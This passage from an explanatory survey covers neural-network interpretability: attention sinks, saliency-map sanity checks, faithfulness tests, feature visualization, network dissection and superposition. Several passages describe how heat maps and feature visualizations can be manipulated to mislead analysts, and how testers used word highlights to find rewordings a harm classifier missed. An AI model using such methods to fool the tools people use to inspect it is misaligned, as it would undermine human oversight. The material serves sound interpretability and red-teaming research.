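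The weights of a head must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its key and value vectors are unusually short. The token still receives high attention weights because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives that a head attending to this token adds almost nothing because the value vector is short, as in the example of the 0.9 weight on a vector of length 0.1.

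Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they keep a deep network from blending its tokens too much. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a sink forms at the first position within two layers even after researchers remove the start marker.

Attention sinks can make a rollout misleading. Suppose every later token gives the first token half of its attention in each layer. Rollout then moves a quarter of the remaining weight to the first token per layer, so after 12 layers the first token has 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%, of the total. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models of this kind unless the analyst corrected for it. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and compared it with a method that suppresses the attention to each token and observes the output. On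 a question-answering dataset, average precision was 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for the other method.

Deleting the first token from the map and rescaling the rest can make a nearly idle head appear selective. If a head gives the sink 0.98 and two other words 0.01 each, rescaling turns those into 0.5 each, as if the head had focused on those two words. Deleting the sink may also discard information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink carries global information that shapes the model's output, and notes that image-processing models also form sinks on patches with little content.

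*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the 2019 experiments were mostly on classifiers. It tests language models more directly, by shifting 16–24% of the attention to other tokens and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

Other tests, such as those in *ICE*, alter the input. On its faithfulness score, where chance would give 50%, attention in a small Llama 3.2 model scored 86.4% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 53.2% on the sentiment of single sentences. Attention in GPT-2 scored 70.8% on news articles but 44.0%, below chance, on film reviews. Gradients were not a safe alternative, since they accounted for most of the English settings in which an explanation did worse than chance when words were deleted. In the three models that *ICE* checked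 for this, explanations that agreed better with human judgement were no more faithful.

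## Testing whether heat maps reflect the model

Researchers rarely know which pixels a trained network uses, so they can't mark its heat map right or wrong. Judging maps by eye doesn't work either. An edge detector outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, yet its output for a photograph of a bird looks much like some published heat maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and proposed that, at a minimum, a map that reflects a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned.

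### Randomizing the network

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layer that produces the logits to the layer that reads the pixels. After each step, it compared the new heat maps with the originals. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps throughout, even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

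In a second test, they shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient maps of such a network differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, and its Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected. Its guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, so an analyst who saw only those maps would have had no reason to suspect that the network had memorised random labels.

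Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird stayed visible after several steps of randomization, and the pixels with large magnitudes stayed much the same. But when Adebayo and colleagues took signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, which randomization doesn't change. If an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, for example, gradient times input gives the first two a score of zero whatever the model's weights are.

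| Network | Slopes | Slope × pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1, −4, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 3, −2 |
| Random | −2, 5, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 3 |

The magnitudes in the last column have a correlation of 0.85 because any network assigns zero to the two black pixels. When the signs are included, the correlation is −0.13, so a map of magnitudes alone hides the difference.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, the maps from the original and randomized Inception networks were only about half as similar. For a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, however, integrated gradients changed after randomization with or without the multiplication. For text, the analyst adds up the shares within each token, so positive and negative shares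 cancel and little of the input's own pattern is left.

### Why some maps hardly change

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation roughly redraws the input image if the network is random and has enough filters. About half of the random filters respond positively to any small patch of the image. A positive response means that a filter partly resembles the patch, and the rest of the filter is random. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that respond positively and receive a positive signal, so the random parts cancel and the patch remains. The ordinary gradient also includes responding filters that receive a negative signal, and these cancel the patch too, leaving noise.

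This argument doesn't depend on the class. About a thousand colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels are enough to redraw the image with an error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues also computed heat maps for a photograph of a tabby cat using a trained VGG-16 network. The guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same whichever class's logit they started from, while the gradient map changed greatly.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in many versions of LRP. Rules that pass on only positive relevance mix it a little more at every layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows the resulting split for two classes, one starting with all its relevance on the first neuron and the other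 with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| 2 | 61% / 39% | 52% / 48% |
| 5 | 57.2% / 42.8% | 57.0% / 43.0% |

After five layers, the map hardly depends on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The common setting α = 2, β = 1 allows some negative relevance, but its maps still converged. The epsilon rule avoids this because it amounts to gradient times input. Of the other propagation rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT kept the classes apart, because its positive and negative contributions influence each other during propagation. When the researchers separated these contributions, DeepLIFT also failed to keep the classes apart.

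*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises such theories because they describe known failures but don't predict new ones. It suggests reading these maps as pictures of the information the network uses, not as scores for individual pixels.

### The dispute over the randomization test

When a picture contains only a digit on a black background, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the heat maps for the two networks can therefore look alike even if each map correctly reflects its network.

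They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the combined images it highlighted the espresso.

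This shows that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on what a network has learned. It gives less support for using the method, because the evidence is a set of example maps from a few tasks. For ordinary photographs of single objects, a good network and a random one can still produce the same heat map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the test itself. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does badly in it. They pointed out that noise does best. A common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares matching patches A and B of two maps and includes the factor

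(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If a method simply drew random dots, the covariance would average zero and so would the score, apart from the small contribution of C. The test would count this as an excellent result. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

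Randomizing the top of a network also leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their original values. A faithful map should change little when randomization has little effect on the network's behaviour.

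The result also depends on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in map appears to fail the test by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps before and after randomization, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. For example, (1, 1.2, 1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1, 1.2, 1) rank their pixels in opposite ways but score 0.98. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a similar discrepancy for LIME and an approximation of Shapley values. Their maps kept the same edges after randomization, with a correlation of about 0.86, although the rankings of the pixels had little in common. The edges come from the first step of both methods, which divides the image into regions of similar colour.

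The test is still good at exposing methods whose maps stay the same when every weight is random, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass, and passing is not hard. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and LRP pass by comparing the gradients of all the logits and setting some pixels to zero. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomization only as a complement to other tests. A simpler check is to compare maps of two different classes from one intact network, as Sixt and colleagues did with the cat and the dog. The objection about half-randomized networks doesn't apply to this check, but noise would pass it too.

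### Removing pixels

Another kind of test changes the image instead of the network. Pixel flipping removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how the output falls. The insertion and deletion tests mentioned with spectral integrated gradients work similarly, and their usual score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

Suppose an image has four patches that add 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 to the output. Restoring them from largest to smallest gives outputs of 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, which average 0.825. Deleting them in the same order gives 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, which average 0.175. The score is the difference, 0.65. A map that ranks the patches in reverse scores −0.15.

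These tests give the opposite result for some methods. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. A method can find the right regions and still give the same map for every class, especially if each photograph shows one object.

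Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, including one transformer. The methods included RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and records the output; Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM; and their own method, Ra-NEM.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Rank correlation with map after randomization |
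|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.294 | 0.075 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | −0.082 |
| RISE | 0.422 | −0.017 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.051 |

By the last column, all five depend on the learned weights, so randomization gives little help in choosing among them.

The score depends on what replaces the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, RISE beat integrated gradients by 0.128 when noise replaced them but by only 0.038 when a blurred copy did. Ra-NEM came first in both cases, partly because it trains a second network to produce maps that score well on these same curves, with the same ways of filling in pixels as the final test. It came only fifth on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 it did best in a related test, which measures how much of an image must turn black before the network's prediction changes. The figure was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients.

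An image with pixels blacked out is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's output may fall just because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this problem. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes ROAR as removing the top-ranked pixels from all the training images and training new classifiers on what is left. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking, but two methods that combine the maps of noisy copies of an image did. One averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes their variance.

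As in the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, though, the new network may not use the same inputs as the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map marks that pixel. When it is removed, a new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct map as a failure. Pixel flipping on the original network would count it as a success.

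Neither kind of test can show whether a feature by itself carries information about the class. In the suppressor example from the discussion of linear models, the best score is x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ averages zero in both classes. Replacing x₂ with its average turns the score into x₁ and raises the error rate from about 1% to about 7%. Retraining on x₁ alone also gives about 7%. Both tests correctly show that x₂ is important to the model, even though x₂ doesn't differ between the classes.

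### Planting the answer

Researchers who build the data themselves know where the information is. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made 64 × 64-pixel images with T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds. In the simplest task, the network identifies which shape is present. In others, the shapes move and rotate, or the class depends on whether both shapes are bright, both are dark or there is one of each. A perfect map marks only pixels of the shapes. The researchers tested 16 methods on networks with at least 80% accuracy and compared the methods with random maps and edge detectors.

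No method was best overall. Most did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, because background pixels can then act as suppressors. With correlated backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all 16 methods on the moving shapes and on the task that combines two shapes. Two networks that solved the same task equally well could get very different maps. The moving shapes stood out strongly from their backgrounds, unlike many real objects, and Clark and colleagues advise caution with those results.

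These scores measure whether a map finds pixels that carry information about the class. If a network subtracts background noise, a map that correctly shows the subtraction loses points in XAI-TRIS but gains them in a deletion test. Clark and colleagues require the pixels a map highlights to be statistically associated with the class, and they doubt that faithfulness tests can replace a test for this association.

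In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) created datasets in which a network had to use a known feature to predict accurately. They changed the labels of real images so that the original content no longer predicted them well, then added a feature, such as a watermark, that did. If the content alone allows 50% accuracy and a network reaches 95%, the network must be using the watermark, so a good map has to mark it. But the high accuracy doesn't prove that the network ignores everything else. The researchers tested heat maps, attention weights and a type of model that selects the words it uses, and found serious deficiencies in all three.

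### Comparing maps with marked regions

In medicine, the closest available reference for a heat map is the area a specialist marks. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with regions that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays for ten conditions. Other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest below the benchmark on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes. Arun and colleagues (2020) put eight methods through several tests on chest X-rays, including localization, weight randomization and agreement between retrained networks, and every method failed at least one test.

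Larger networks don't reliably produce better heat maps. Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes, using two scores. The largest network had the best maps in 11. Another 31 showed a significant difference, but a smaller network did as well as the largest or better. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Pretraining on other images made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it improved localisation in only 15 of 60 comparisons.

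One of the scores is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the region the specialist marked, using as many pixels as the region contains. A random ranking would score, on average, the share of the image that the region covers.

| Dataset | Share expected from a random ranking | Scores across all networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18% | 20–38% |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 30% | 29–46% |
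| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1–3% |

Many of these maps are barely better than chance at locating the disease, although almost all the networks for the first two datasets had an AUC of at least 0.98. A doctor who expects the bright area to contain the disease will be misled, whether the map is wrong about what the network used or the network used something outside the diseased region.

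### Manipulated maps and conflicting methods

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The network gave each photograph the same label as before, but its heat map highlighted different parts of the image. This happened with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered images so that the heat map resembled a picture they had chosen, while the network's output stayed nearly constant.

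The small network from the background section shows how a tiny change to the input can alter the gradient while barely affecting the output. At the input (2.51, 2.50), class B leads class A by 3.00, and the gradient of this lead is (0, 4), so only x₂ seems to matter. Lowering x₁ by 0.02 switches off one hidden neuron. The lead only falls to 2.98, but its gradient becomes (2, 2), so the two features now seem equally important. Both gradients are correct, because the function has a fold where the neuron switches off, and its slope differs on either side. A deep network has an enormous number of these folds, and an attacker can search for a tiny change that crosses the ones that alter the heat map but leave the prediction the same.

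Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the maps' vulnerability to manipulation to the sharp bending of the network's function. They made the maps harder to manipulate by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smoother function. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that softplus also brought the sum of integrated gradients closer to the change in output it should equal. Some maps are unstable even without an attacker. In the comparison by Møller and colleagues, slight noise in the image changed gradient maps and integrated gradients more than eight times as much as it changed Ra-NEM's maps. A stable map isn't necessarily a good one, though, since an edge detector's output is also stable.

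Methods also conflict on a single unaltered image. On one eye scan in *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods emphasised a narrow area near the bottom, while Grad-CAM and the network's built-in map were more diffuse. Krishna and colleagues, who found low correlations between six methods, also asked data scientists what they do when explanations disagree. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Sarpong and Commey trace such problems to the choice of baseline, the way removed pixels are filled in, and random sampling. Two maps that differ for these reasons may both be correct but measure different things, and picking the one that looks better doesn't reveal what it measures.

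### Hidden cues

The best-known success of heat maps concerns horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. LRP maps showed that it was often looking at the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a tag naming their source. The researchers then tested this directly. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it saw a horse. (The classifier was of an older type, not a neural network, but LRP can also run backwards through its calculations.)

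The tag was easy to find because it was visible, always in the same corner, and obviously unrelated to horses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without these advantages. They planted misleading cues in the training data, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and checked whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including heat maps, were ineffective, especially for cues with no particular location, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

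The two results are compatible. A heat map can suggest that a network is using something it shouldn't, and editing the image can then confirm it, as it did for the tag. A map that looks reasonable is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, if a network recognises a disease by the overall sharpness of the scan, the map's brightest pixels may well still lie on the lungs.

### Studies with users

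Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed people the predictions of image classifiers with heat maps and asked whether the classifiers were fit for use. Some of the classifiers were defective. The participants failed to identify these from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested with 320 lay participants and 11 experts whether heat maps help people check a classifier's answers. Overall, the maps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images. On a harder task, telling dog breeds apart, people using the maps with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank heat maps were also poor predictors of how well people did with the maps.

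Colin and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 people study heat maps and then predict what a classifier would do with new images. The maps helped when the classifier had a simple bias, such as telling huskies from wolves by the background, and when it used details of leaves that untrained people wouldn't notice. They did not help people understand a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs.

Heat maps of text have helped people attack a model. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to catch story endings in which someone gets hurt, and gave testers a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced its score. The testers used the highlights to find rewordings that the classifier missed. They could see immediately whether each rewording worked, so a misleading highlight wasted one attempt.

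## Finding what makes a neuron respond

A heat map concerns a single input. To find out what a neuron does in general, researchers look for inputs that activate it strongly. They can search a dataset for such inputs, build new ones, or compare the neuron's activations with concepts that people have already labelled. In image networks, they usually treat a whole convolutional channel as one neuron.

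### Searching a dataset

The simplest method is to run the network on a large dataset, record the neuron's activation for every input and look at the inputs that activate it most. If the top nine photographs all show dog snouts, the obvious guess is that the neuron detects snouts.

That guess is based on a tiny part of the neuron's behaviour. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for snouts and 6 for other fur, and the dataset has 500 pictures of snouts and 50,000 of other fur. The nine pictures with the highest activations will all show snouts, although 99% of the pictures that activate the neuron show something else. Looking at examples from several levels of activation makes this mistake less likely.

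The pattern a neuron appears to respond to can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated the same neurons in four datasets, drawn from Wikipedia, books, Quora questions and a question-answering task. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but its top sentences in another dataset could suggest a different one. This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the top sentences are just the best matches available in that slice.

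Even a clear pattern in a neuron's top images doesn't prove that the neuron is a special unit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the top images for random weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer looked just as coherent as those for single neurons. The claim that neurons are the natural parts of a network therefore needs evidence that neurons do better than random mixtures.

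### Building an input by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation starts with a random or grey image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation a(x). Backpropagation gives the slope for every pixel, as it does for a gradient map, but here the program changes the image and repeats the calculation hundreds of times. The usual objective includes a penalty R, called a regulariser:

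maximise a(x) − λR(x)

For the neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) from the background section, gradient ascent without a penalty raises both inputs forever. If R is the sum of the squared inputs and λ is 0.1, the slope of the penalised objective with respect to each input x is 1 − 0.2x while the neuron is on. A step of size 1 from (3, 3) leads to (3.4, 3.4), and ascent settles at (5, 5), where the activation is 6. With λ at 0.05, it would settle at (10, 10). The neuron makes both inputs rise equally, and the penalty limits how far they rise. Ascent fails from (1, 1) because the neuron is off and its slope is zero. Programs can avoid this by maximising the sum that enters the ReLU.

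Simonyan and colleagues used the same squared penalty when generating images to represent whole classes, such as "dumbbell" or "dalmatian". They maximised the class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when other logits fall.

With only a weak penalty, the results tend to look like noise. In a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the program can raise the activation by combining many tiny changes. If the typical slope is 0.001, moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation adds about 1.5, and nothing in the objective makes neighbouring pixels change together. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that looked like static to people but that a network assigned to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence.

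Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, sorted the remedies, called regularisers, by how much they assume about images. A program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image every few steps. It can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The strongest regulariser uses a second model, trained on photographs, to allow only realistic images. Stronger regularisers give more recognisable pictures but make it hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the regulariser. Olah and colleagues also generated several images at once, rewarding differences between them, which can reveal a second kind of input that a single image would miss.

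These pictures can be made to deceive. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the synthetic image for a neuron showed something unrelated to what the neuron did on photographs. Their trick exploits the fact that synthetic images are easy to tell from photographs. Let F be the neuron's normal activation, D the activation of a neuron that responds to some chosen picture, and C a detector that is 1 for synthetic images and 0 for photographs. With a large constant k, the altered neuron computes

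ReLU(F − kC) + ReLU(D − k(1 − C)).

On a photograph this equals F, so the network works as before. Gradient ascent starts from noise, where C is 1, so it increases D instead and produces the chosen picture.

An honest developer wouldn't build such a circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that many layers of an ordinary network process synthetic images for a class quite differently from photographs of that class. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the network, the image that maximises a neuron's activation can't guarantee predictions about its activation on other inputs, because a function's maximum only sets an upper limit on its other values. This result resembles the impossibility theorem for attributions, and Bilodeau co-authored both papers.

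### Real photographs against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from each kind of picture. Participants studied images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, along with images that produced low activation. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

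| Reference images | Several images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 65% |
| Photographs from the dataset | 92% | 73% |

The photographs were meant as a simple baseline. People who saw them were also faster and more confident, and the advantage held for both experts and lay people.

The new photographs in this test produced very high or very low activations, and such extreme cases naturally resemble each other. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered different patches of one photograph and asked people which covered version activated the neuron more. People with synthetic images were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for people with no reference images. Examples from the dataset helped about as much as the synthetic images.

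### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), replaces the human judge with a score. It needs a dataset in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours.

1. Run the network on the whole dataset and find the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
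2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that carry both marks by the number that carry at least one:

overlap = |neuron ∩ concept| / |neuron ∪ concept|

The sums run over all the relevant images together. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04.

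That cut-off is lenient. Suppose a neuron marks 5,000 of a dataset's million pixels, and people have labelled 20,000 as dog. If 2,000 pixels are in both sets, the overlap is 2,000/23,000 ≈ 0.09, well above the cut-off, even though 60% of the neuron's marked area isn't dog and the neuron misses 90% of the dog pixels. The score is also biased against common concepts. If sky covers 200,000 pixels and all 5,000 of the neuron's pixels are sky, it scores only 5,000/200,000 = 0.025. The method can also only match neurons to concepts that people have labelled. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the list of concepts by combining labels into rules such as "water or river, but not blue".

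Bau and colleagues also applied the method to a rotated layer, in which the neurons are replaced with random mixtures that carry exactly the same information. They found far fewer distinct concept detectors than in the original layer. The neurons were therefore special in that respect, even though Szegedy and colleagues had found that their top images looked no more coherent than those of random mixtures.

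### Do readable neurons matter to the output?

A neuron can respond selectively to snow without affecting the rest of the network. To check whether the neuron affects the output, researchers ablate it, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and measure any change in the output.

Early results discouraged hopes of understanding networks through their most readable neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that neurons responding mainly to one class were no more important to a network's accuracy than other neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed how selective neurons became during training. They made the neurons of one image classifier 2.5 times less selective for classes without losing any accuracy, and found that increasing selectivity made networks perform worse.

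But overall accuracy can hide a neuron's importance to a single class. If a network sorts images into 365 kinds of scene, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, therefore looked at one class at a time. In a scene classifier, they ranked the 512 neurons of one layer by their importance for recognising ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountain tops, houses and tree tops.

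| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |

Guessing would score 50% in the middle column. Keeping only these 20 neurons and removing the other 492 left ski resort accuracy at 77.7%. So a small group of neurons, several of them readable, accounted for most of the network's accuracy on this class. The studies by Morcos and by Leavitt don't contradict this, since selectivity for a class differs from responding to a concept such as snow.

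Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. If the output depends on max(h₁, h₂) and the two neurons have equal activations, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, even though removing both would change it.

### Neurons with several meanings

All three methods assume that a neuron has one meaning. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual argument that the neuron isn't detecting a property cats and cars share, such as sleekness. A sleekness neuron should also produce synthetic images of snakes and ferrets, but neurons like this one produced only cats and cars.

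Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%.

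The leading account of why this happens is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and that it fits them in by letting unrelated features share. Suppose a network has to pass on two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, through a single number h. It can compute

h = x₁ − x₂

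and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works perfectly unless both features are on at once, when h is 0 and both disappear. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, that happens in 0.25% of cases. A network that used h for x₁ alone would miss x₂ in 5% of cases. Sharing is a bargain for rare features, but not for features that are on half the time, since they would collide in a quarter of cases.

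Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on artificial data, with the rule

recovered x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W squeezes many features into a few numbers and Wᵀ expands them again. When features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had numbers. Five features in two numbers, for example, took up directions like the corners of a regular pentagon. If one corner lies along the first number's axis, the five features contribute 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 to that number, so anyone who reads it by itself finds a response to all five.

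These results show that training can produce superposition when the features are rare and unrelated, but not how much of the polysemanticity in large networks comes from superposition. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that neurons can end up with several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, because one neuron's random starting weights happen to favour two features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It found evidence of superposition in the early layers, and neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context in the middle layers.

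Because of superposition, much of the field nonetheless stopped studying neurons directly and began training sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger learned set, and researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this approach to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

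### Was the early evidence misread?

Cammarata, who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, changed position in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are readable after all and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, labels the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The old test with snakes and ferrets doesn't rule this out, because it looked for a shared meaning rather than a shared outline. A further test would be to measure the neuron's response to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

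*Zoom In* had also presented a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing information about cars in the dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

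Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were readable. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The essay also covers versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks resort to superposition when they run short of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

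Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still seem to have several meanings. A neuron learns to detect one thing and then adds others, each close to something it already detects. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw it only at the end of training, that neuron would look polysemantic. Researchers can test this idea if they saved copies of the network during training. Without those copies, the idea is too easy to apply, because a person can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things.

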